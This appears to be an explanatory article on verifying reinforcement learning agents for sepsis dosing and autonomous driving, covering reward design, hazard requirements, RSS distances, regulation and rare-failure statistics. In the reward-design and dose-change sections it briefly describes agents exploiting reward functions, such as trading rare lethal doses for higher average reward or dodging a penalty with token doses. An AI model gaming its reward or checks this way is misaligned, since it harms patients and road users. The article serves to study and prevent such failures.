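# Verifying reinforcement learning agents in healthcare and autonomous driving: finding rare harmful actions

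## What reinforcement learning agents do and why their rare actions matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards for their results. Researchers have applied it to drug dosing and mechanical ventilation in intensive care, and to steering and braking in cars. Such a program can have a high average reward and still give a dangerous dose or drive into a closed lane once in many thousands of decisions. Verification means checking the trained program against stated requirements. Verification is hard in medicine and driving largely because the worst actions are so rare that ordinary testing misses them.

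### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that makes decisions. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, describe its work as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward. The new state depends partly on chance, since the same dose can affect two patients differently. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network because there are too many possible states to list in a table.

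An agent might help treat a patient in intensive care for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours it reads the patient's blood pressure, urine output and laboratory values, and recommends an amount of intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Four hours is a usual interval in this research, used by several of the sepsis and ventilation studies listed in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026). The agent might receive a large reward if the patient survives and smaller rewards for better measurements along the way. In a car, the agent reads the positions and speeds of the surrounding traffic several times a second and sets the steering and the brakes. Its reward might grow with the distance covered and fall with each collision. A whole hospital stay or car trip is called a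 trajectory.

The return of a trajectory τ, G(τ), is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms apply a discount factor so that later rewards count for less. Because the same policy can produce different trajectories, training aims to maximize the expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], the average return over all the trajectories policy π could produce, weighted by their probability. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) stresses that expected return ranks all policies, and that changing the reward function will generally change the ranking. Even a perfect learning algorithm will therefore produce a bad policy if the reward function ranks a bad policy highest.

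### How an average hides a rare harm

Suppose that policy A earns 1 point per decision and never does serious harm. Policy B earns 1.01 points per decision, but once in 10,000 decisions it gives a lethal dose, for which the reward function deducts 50 points. The deduction averages 0.005 points per decision, so B still averages about 1.005. An algorithm that correctly maximises expected return will therefore choose B.

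At one decision every four hours, a five-day stay contains 30 decisions, so B kills roughly one patient in 333. A test on 100 such patients, or 3,000 decisions, would probably not reveal this, because the chance of seeing no lethal dose is about 74 per cent. In that case, B's measured average would be 1.01, which is better than its true average.

A larger penalty for the lethal dose can put A ahead of B, but it doesn't rule out lethal doses. B gains 100 points on A over 10,000 decisions, so any penalty below 100 leaves B ahead. With a penalty of 1,000 points, B's average falls to 0.91 and A scores higher. But a policy that earned the same 1.01 and gave the lethal dose once in 200,000 decisions would average 1.005 and beat A again. For this reason, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) argues that designers should not express hard clinical exclusions only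 as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away. The alternative is a separate constraint or a shield, which is a component that replaces any action that breaks a safety rule.

Knox and colleagues did similar arithmetic on reward functions from published research on reinforcement learning for driving, nine of which allowed the calculation. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space. The team then worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score higher than staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

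These reward functions were written for research, one of them for a racing game, and date from 2021 or earlier. They were also lenient for a reason, because an agent that drives badly at first and is penalized heavily for each collision may correctly learn that its best course is not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a competent policy, or raise the collision penalty in steps during training until it reaches its proper value.

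### Where rare harmful actions come from

In the example of policy B, the reward function gives the harm too little weight. A reward function can also leave a harm out entirely. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, trained two agents on the records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to recommend hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One agent's reward counted only the patient's reported pain. The other's also penalized death up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times the weight given to pain. On stays held back from training, they measured how close the doctors' actual doses came to each agent's recommendations. Mortality tended to be higher when the doses were closer to the pain-only agent's recommendations (a correlation of 0.119) and lower when they were closer to the other agent's (−0.316).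 The two agents differed most over patients with many other illnesses.

Neither agent treated any patients, and the correlations do not establish that the pain-only doses would have killed anyone, because the sickest patients receive different drugs for reasons that the records only partly capture. Still, the result is what one would expect from a reward that does not include survival. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem with a separate safety cost, based mainly on blood lactate, because the reward alone may not penalise hazardous patient states enough. Rewards for driving agents have a similar problem. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers set collision penalties by hand, and no existing standard defines safety in a form that a reward function could use.

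A correct penalty for harm does not help much if the agent hardly ever meets the situation in which it applies. Liu and Feng (2022) explain why in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A learning algorithm improves a neural network by estimating, from a batch of experience, which small change to the network would raise the expected reward. If only a fraction ρ of the experience bears on safety, the rest adds mostly noise to the safety-related part of the estimate. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of an estimate from all the data is at least 1/ρ times the variance of one that uses only the safety-critical events, which is a factor of at least a million when one event in a million is critical. Selecting the critical events is itself difficult, because the network needs both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing.

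A driving agent can generate more near misses in simulation, but a treatment agent usually learns offline, from decisions doctors have already made. Zhao notes that it may recommend rare actions where the records support them least. For example, doctors almost never give a large vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is normal, so the records contain almost no evidence of its effects. The network still assigns the dose a value, and if that estimate is too high, the policy selects it. Romero-Hernández and Camara used two common countermeasures: they took the lower of two value estimates, and they penalised doses that differed greatly from the doctors'. These measures make unsupported actions less likely, but the evidence about those actions is still missing.

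Errors can also grow along a trajectory, because a policy's actions determine which states it meets next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that a policy that withstands small disturbances at every step may still become unsafe over many steps. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports such growth in driving models at ordinary junctions. Four leading models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded scene. When the same models had to continue from wherever their own steering had taken them, in simulators reconstructed from real roads, they completed between 9 and 68 per cent of turns, depending on the model and the simulator.

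The team then rotated the car by four degrees as it entered the junction in individual turns. This made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed, in each case only when the rotation was to one particular side. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Rotating each plan back by the car's heading error made 36 of 71 failed turns succeed, while the same correction with a random sign made 3 succeed. The rotation test did not include AutoVLA or Alpamayo, the two model families that Gao and colleagues describe as tuned by reinforcement learning, although both also failed many turns in the main benchmark. These failures are also not rare. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, which can affect any policy that acts on the results of its own actions, but it does not estimate how often a deployed car would fail.

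Finally, conditions change after training. Hospitals revise their protocols, doctors adapt to the software, and motorway ramps close. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes an attempt to transfer the AI Clinician, a sepsis agent trained on intensive-care records, to emergency departments. There, measurements came at different times and more were missing, diagnoses were less certain, and treatment varied more. A policy can also cause such changes. Zhao observes that once a new policy alters treatment, patients enter states for which the old records contain little data, and the more the policy departs from past practice, the more of it remains untested.

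### Proof, search and statistical estimate

Researchers use "verification" for three activities that support different conclusions. One requirement they could verify is that the sepsis agent never recommends a large vasopressor dose while blood pressure is normal.

A successful proof shows that no input in a stated range causes a violation, including inputs that no one has tried. Landers and Doryab call a proof method sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it always reaches a definite yes or no. Complete methods for neural networks can take exponentially longer as the network grows, and many practical tools are sound but incomplete. These tools compute an outer limit on what the network could output, and if that limit crosses into the forbidden region, they may be unable to determine whether a violation exists. Most mature tools also examine one decision at a time, so a proof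 about each individual steering command would not rule out the slow drift that Gao and colleagues found.

Search, or falsification, looks for a counterexample, and a single one proves that the agent breaks the requirement. Finding none proves little, because a different or longer search might have succeeded. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combined search with proof on reinforcement learning agents, one of which doses insulin in a simulator. They condensed each agent's recorded trajectories into a small graph and checked the graph by computer. When the check found no violation, they did not call the agent safe, because the graph might lack a transition that the recordings missed. They then searched from states with high estimated risk and little data. Their program reports a violation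 when a learned risk score passes a threshold, so each such report must be replayed in the simulator before it counts as a counterexample.

Statistical testing estimates how often the agent fails. The tester samples trajectories as they would occur in use and counts the failures. If none appear in *n* independent decisions, the failure probability is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. For policy B, 3,000 decisions without a lethal dose would support only the claim that such doses occur less than once in 1,000 decisions, a limit ten times the true rate. Even that claim is unsupported if the test patients differ from those the agent will treat.

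### Medicine and driving compared

Driving developers can use these methods far more than healthcare developers can. A driving developer can let an agent crash in simulation as often as necessary and rerun one junction from several slightly different starts, as Gao and colleagues did. No one has a comparably trusted simulator of a critically ill patient. Romero-Hernández and Camara relied on agreement with doctors because they had no provably accurate model of what would have happened under other doses. Zhao finds that most studies in the field are retrospective and that few prospective evaluations exist.

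The same difference appears where developers use reinforcement learning to fine-tune large pretrained models. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) presents SepsisAgent, a language model that proposes a fluid and vasopressor dose, tests it in a simulator learned from patient data, and revises it before prescribing. The last stage of its training is reinforcement learning in that simulator. On recorded sepsis cases, it scored better than earlier agents on estimated value and measures of unsafe actions, but a simulator learned from records is probably least accurate for treatments that doctors rarely gave. For driving, *FocusDrive* (2026) describes a vision-language model that writes several plans for the same scene. Training reinforces the plans that score better than the others on collision avoidance, road compliance, time to collision,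 comfort and progress. Because the reward scores each plan separately, it can miss errors that build up as the car drives on.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for its human benchmark. Waymo's software combines several methods, so these figures do not measure reinforcement learning by itself. Even this distance is short for studying the rarest events. Liu and Feng put the human rate at about one fatality per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have two or three fatalities over the same distance.

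A driving error endangers passengers, as well as pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never chose to ride in the car. The error is usually obvious at once, and US rules require operators to report every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after its taxis drove past ramp closures into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, published on 18 June.

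A harmful dose affects one patient who is already gravely ill, and the resulting death may come weeks later and appear to be caused by the disease. If one in five sepsis patients would die anyway, policy B would raise mortality from 20 per cent to about 20.2 per cent. A conventional randomised trial would need more than 400,000 patients in each arm to detect this difference reliably.

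## Turning hazards into requirements that can be checked

Searching directly for policy B's lethal dose is much faster than counting deaths in a trial, but someone must first write down which doses count as lethal for which patients. This statement is a requirement, and most of the work of writing it happens before any testing.

### The parts of a requirement

Safety engineers start from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm. "The agent might underdose a patient in shock" names a hazard, but no one can test for it without knowing which patients count as being in shock, which treatments count as too little, and how many such choices are tolerable. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, settled the first two points for a sepsis agent by specifying a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg and a treatment of no vasopressor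 and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour. A program can search a million recorded decisions for that combination. The tolerated frequency might be one in 10,000 decisions, the doctors' own rate, or zero, which only a proof could establish.

This is a rule about one action. Landers and Doryab write such rules as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, meaning that for every input x in a set X, the network f must produce an output in an allowed set Y. Here X contains every state with a pressure below 55, and Y contains every action except giving almost no treatment. Checking the rule does not require knowing what happens to the patient next, which is useful in medicine, where simulators are poor.

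Other rules concern a whole trajectory. A hospital might forbid an agent from leaving low blood pressure untreated for eight hours, or from raising a vasopressor from nothing to the maximum in one step. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) writes requirements on courses of treatment in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Landers and Doryab distinguish safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). "The patient eventually receives a vasopressor" is a liveness property. No finite record can violate it, because the drug might still come later, so it needs a deadline to be useful at the bedside.

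A third kind of rule concerns outcomes, such as death, a collision or a dangerous laboratory value. Two treatment papers from 2026 use blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* uses a safety cost for one group of patients that increases once lactate passes 2.0 mmol/L. That cost also includes low urine output, low blood oxygen and a mean pressure above 85 mmHg. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* sets its lactate safety threshold for sepsis at 8.5 mmol/L. A very sick patient can exceed either threshold even under the best possible treatment, so a high value does not prove the agent chose badly.

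### Sudden changes of dose

Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a dose change affects the patient almost at once. A sharp increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sharp decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors therefore change the dose gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) asked whether a reinforcement learning agent would do the same. They trained one on American intensive-care records, closely following a published method, and examined its recommendations for 2,160 patients it had not trained on. The agent chose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The hazard was a move between the lowest and highest levels in a single step.

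Doctors had taken that action in 57 patients (2.6 per cent), while the agent recommended it in 756 (35 per cent). The agent's average score did not reveal this difference, since its estimated return was higher than the doctors' (10.9 against 7.16).

Jia and colleagues kept the same reward but gave the agent an extra input, the change from the previous dose. They also added a term to the training loss (the error that training minimises) to penalise any change above 0.75. The retrained agent recommended the largest jump in 170 patients (7.87 per cent). Its estimated return fell to 8.07, still above the doctors' figure.

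They tested the two changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. As written in the paper, the new penalty depends only on which dose the network ranks highest. Small adjustments to the network usually don't change which dose that is, so the penalty gives gradient-based training little signal, and the extra input may account for most of the effect. An agent could also avoid the penalty by giving a token dose first, because a jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, which is below the threshold. Still, the paper's plot of each patient's largest change suggests smoother dosing in general. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) warns of the same problem in its simulated benchmark, where policies that look only at the current state may change vasopressor doses abruptly.

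The hazard had come from clinical knowledge. A follow-up paper, *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), set out a procedure for finding others. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine learning engineers went through the hospital's treatment routine step by step and asked what would happen if something were missing, unneeded, late or incorrect. They left out "early" because doctors still disagree about whether earlier vasopressors help. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change of dose, and a delay.

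The team then traced the sudden change back to 19 possible causes. These included a kinked line, a nurse's arithmetic error, test results from the wrong patient, and a doctor accepting the agent's bad advice. Five causes lay in the agent's development: its inputs, reward, loss function, training settings and data. The team wrote a requirement for each of these five, under an overall requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". They judged that the redesigned agent met the overall requirement, although it recommended the largest jump in nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did. The requirement set no numerical limit, so it is hard to say what result would have failed.

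### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

Festor and colleagues defined four hazards for the AI Clinician, covering too little and too much of each of its two treatments. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Hazard | Patient's state | Hazardous choice | How often doctors made it in that state |
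|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 decisions |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Untreated low fluid volume | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
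| Too much fluid | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

Doctors made one of these choices in 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decisions, or 2.2 per cent. The AI Clinician would have made 20,079 such choices, about 6 per cent fewer. It did better than the doctors on three hazards, but the difference for untreated low fluid volume was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure.

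Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, which had depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The new reward also deducted 30 points for each hazardous choice, a figure they found by trial and error. The retrained agent made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors but only 5.7 per cent fewer than the original agent. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, though the researchers point out that some fall was to be expected because the new reward added penalties.

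The new agent still made a hazardous choice about once in every 52 decisions because, as with policy B, a penalty does not rule an action out. These counts all come from the data on which the agents trained, so the agents might do worse on new patients. The significance test treated decisions as independent, although many concerned the same patient a few hours apart. This probably made the differences look more certain than they are.

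Doctors left more than half of all very low pressures untreated, so either they often make a serious mistake or the definition includes reasonable choices. Festor and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so doctors may have knowingly tolerated the low pressure. Some dying patients probably remained in the data despite attempts to exclude them, and some patients with brain injuries need a high blood pressure. Part of the agent's advantage over the doctors may therefore come from rules that don't account for what the doctors knew.

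### A formula for following distance

In driving, a requirement written as one formula can cover a whole class of crashes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance supplier, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS states common-sense rules of careful driving mathematically. The simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind. RSS applies to any driving policy, learned or programmed.

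Suppose the rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. In the worst case the front car brakes at its hardest, B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to react and accelerates at a during that time, and then brakes only at a modest rate, b. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

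Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car reacts in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² while reacting, and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres while reacting and 96.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe gap is 55.1 metres.

Under RSS, a gap shorter than d is dangerous. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds, after which it must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never runs into the car in front. Every dangerous period starts from a gap that was safe a moment earlier, and the formula leaves enough room to stop from there. A rule about single actions therefore gives a guarantee about the whole trip. The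 sepsis rules give no such guarantee, because no one has an equally reliable formula for how a patient's body responds.

The guarantee depends on the assumed values. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car can hit it at about 38 km/h even if it kept the required 55-metre gap. Assuming the front car can stop instantly would raise the required gap to 111 metres and make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values.

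They also do not guarantee that the car will never crash. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it, so RSS is meant only to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". That holds only if the car also perceives other vehicles accurately, and if "cause" is used as RSS defines it.

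*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that, in two dimensions, a situation counts as dangerous only when the gaps ahead and to the side are both too small. Even then, a crash may be far from certain. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test scenarios, calls the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distances intentionally conservative and substitutes shorter ones based on physical limits. A tester who counted every short gap as a failure would therefore greatly overstate the crash rate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) builds a similar distance into a reinforcement learning agent for motorways.

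### From hazard to verification plan

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. Festor and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building safety cases. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The original method checks fixed sets of training and test data. A reinforcement learning agent usually produces its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL replaces these sets with separate plans for training, the developers' tests and verification.

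The method has six stages. The developers define the system's task, setting and hazards, and then translate the resulting safety requirements into requirements on the agent. They write the training and test plans, while an independent team writes the verification plan without showing it to the developers. The developers train and test the agent, and the independent team tries to find where the agent fails. Finally, the agent goes into the complete system, with a log of its errors. If any stage fails, the work may return to an earlier one.

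Imrie and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated delivery vehicle steered by a reinforcement learning agent. The vehicle must reach a goal within 250 timesteps, past eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. A hazard study found that about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones would put the cargo at substantial risk. This led to three requirements: reach the goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions. These limits are far too loose for a road vehicle, but they illustrate the method.

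The verification team ran 500 missions with random layouts and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It used another 5,000 runs to build a simplified probability model, which it checked by computer.

| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal: at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Time in unsafe zones: at most 20 timesteps | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
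| Hit the obstacle: at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The agent met all three requirements from random starts but failed two of them from starts near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to revise the plans. The targeted missions were worth running because they revealed failures that neither the random tests nor the probability model had shown.

The passes were also weaker evidence than they seem. A measured success rate of 60.8 per cent over 500 missions is compatible with a true rate of about 56 to 65 per cent. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the team compared it with an average. An average of 15.51 timesteps could include many missions well above 20, so even the random tests did not establish that the agent met this requirement. The published formulas also swap two labels, so a vehicle that crashed in 60 per cent of its missions would satisfy the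 first requirement as printed. The results suggest that the team checked the version it intended, but a computer will check a mistaken requirement exactly as it is written.

### What regulators ask for

Vehicle regulators have adopted the safety case. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It covers systems that do all the driving under defined conditions, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The vehicle must be at least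 as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk (Shoosmiths, *UN automated driving regulation*).

A parallel Global Technical Regulation offers the same approach to countries that include the United States. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the regulation does not set a single performance figure. The co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The manufacturer must therefore argue that the remaining rate of rare harm is reasonable. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, similarly supplement performance tests with manufacturer documents showing that the system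 is free of unreasonable safety risks.

Siddartha Khastgir, a vehicle-safety researcher, calls the UN regulation technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A learned driving policy therefore has to meet the same general standard as a programmed one. In December 2025 the drafters did discuss a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, according to a list of papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. A proposal from June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limits. This documentation matters a great deal for rare failures because developers mostly look for them in simulation.

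England's National Health Service requires a safety case for health software under two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. Jia and colleagues observed in 2021 that such standards are designed around conventionally written programs and poorly suited to programs learned from data. By 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed a framework for assuring machine learning software throughout its life cycle. Festor and colleagues suggested that hazard studies like theirs could supply part of the evidence before a product reaches the market.

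### Hazards that no one listed

Checking an agent against requirements can reveal only the harms that someone thought to write down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this objection to testing on lists of driving scenarios, since developers may tune a car to pass the list, and passing is weak evidence about other situations. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their list of four hazards is incomplete and omits, for example, giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure.

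Some hazards also depend on information missing from the data. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through skin and breath, which electronic records do not capture. An agent may therefore recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much. A rule based on recorded values cannot fully prevent this. Festor and colleagues' rule against excess fluid addresses the same danger, but it relies on central venous pressure, which they describe as a poor proxy for fluid volume.

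Guidewords make the list less dependent on memory because the team must consider every way each step could go wrong, but they cannot supply knowledge that no one on the team has. A general rule such as RSS covers situations that no one has imagined, as long as its assumptions hold. It can fail when an unforeseen event breaks an assumption, such as when the front car brakes harder than B, but the list of assumptions is short enough for a car to monitor as it drives.

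Another approach is to limit the harm from any error, whatever its cause. Jia and colleagues propose that the doctor write down a dose before seeing the agent's recommendation, then make the final decision. This should help the doctor notice a strange recommendation, although people defer to computers, and the team lists that deference among its 19 causes. Monitoring the agent in use can also reveal new hazards, but only after the agent has encountered them.

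Rules about outcomes avoid the objection, because a death counts whatever led to it, but detecting a small increase in deaths takes an enormous number of patients. Adding more rules about actions requires fewer patients, but the rules can conflict. A strict limit on sudden changes of dose would slow treatment for a patient whose blood pressure collapses, and Jia and colleagues also list delay as a hazard. A team that checks each rule separately may never notice a patient for whom every permitted dose is dangerous.

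## Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Once a requirement is precise enough for a computer to check, a tester can count how many test runs violate it. If the failure is rare, the count is usually zero. A long run of passing tests is still evidence that the failure is rare, and the tester can use a short calculation to measure how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

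(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the limit of about 3/n mentioned earlier. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that a dosing agent makes a lethal error less than once in 10,000 decisions, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 decisions without one. At 30 decisions per five-day stay, that is 1,000 stays. Decisions about the same patient are not independent, but counting whole stays avoids this problem and needs the same number of patients. A thousand clean stays put the failure rate below 3 in 1,000 stays, or one in 333, the rate at which the imaginary policy B kills patients.

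Agents that meet the safety requirement often fail this test. An agent that errs once in 20,000 decisions is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of making 30,000 decisions without an error. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, an agent must err no more than about once in 285,000 decisions.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for RAND, an American research institute. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's taxis had covered roughly the same distance by June 2026.

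Other questions require far more driving:

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

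The mileages in the last row give the fleet an 80 per cent chance of proving its advantage. If the fleet were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers, it would need to drive 215 billion miles to prove that its death rate was lower. Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculations treat the human rate as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

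### Software updates and prior confidence

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same failure probability. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that software updates and changing environments can break this assumption. A fleet that needs years to collect its miles will probably change its software many times, and strictly speaking, each update creates a new agent with no record.

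More training can make an agent less safe. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested 50 versions of a reinforcement learning agent that keeps a simulated human body standing, saved at regular intervals during training. They ran each version 160,000 times. The failure rate did not fall steadily, and choosing the final version would not have given a reliable agent.

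Bayesian methods start from the confidence a developer already has and update it with test results. Zhao and colleagues describe a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only part of a prior belief and assumes the worst about the rest. For example, suppose that design reviews and proofs make a developer 90 per cent confident that a dosing agent errs at most once in 100,000 decisions. The limit is one error in 10,000. The worst assumption is that a good agent errs exactly once in 100,000 decisions and a bad one just over once in 10,000, since a bad agent close to the limit is the hardest to detect. After n clean decisions, the odds that the agent is good are

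9 × e^(0.00009n)

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, after about 8,300 clean decisions instead of 30,000. A developer who starts only 50 per cent confident would need almost 33,000. The amount of testing required therefore depends heavily on the prior belief, and an overconfident developer could stop much too early.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, argue that car developers need prior confidence in any case, because they cannot practically do enough trial driving before mass deployment. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list by a co-author of a Bayesian reply to Kalra and Paddock, similarly argues that nobody develops a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in it. Later work by the same group allows for changes in the car or its use. The post adds that strong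 claims remain hard to prove.

### Importance sampling

A tester can learn more from each run by creating dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. The results then need a correction, because the tests contain more danger than ordinary use. Let u(x) be the probability of situation x in use, and t(x) its probability in the tests. Each test receives the weight w(x) = u(x)/t(x), and the estimated failure probability is

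p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a failure and 0 if it does not.

If a driving agent meets ice on 0.1 per cent of its trips, crashes on 10 per cent of those, and never crashes otherwise, its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary test trips, a tester would expect one icy trip and 0.1 crashes, so the most likely result is no crash.

Now the tester puts ice in half of the 1,000 trips. About 50 of the 500 icy trips end in a crash. Ice is 500 times as common in the tests as in use, so each crash counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. The weighted total is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 trips gives 1 in 10,000, the true rate. The typical error of this estimate is about 14 per cent. Ordinary testing would need more than 500,000 trips to get an error that small.

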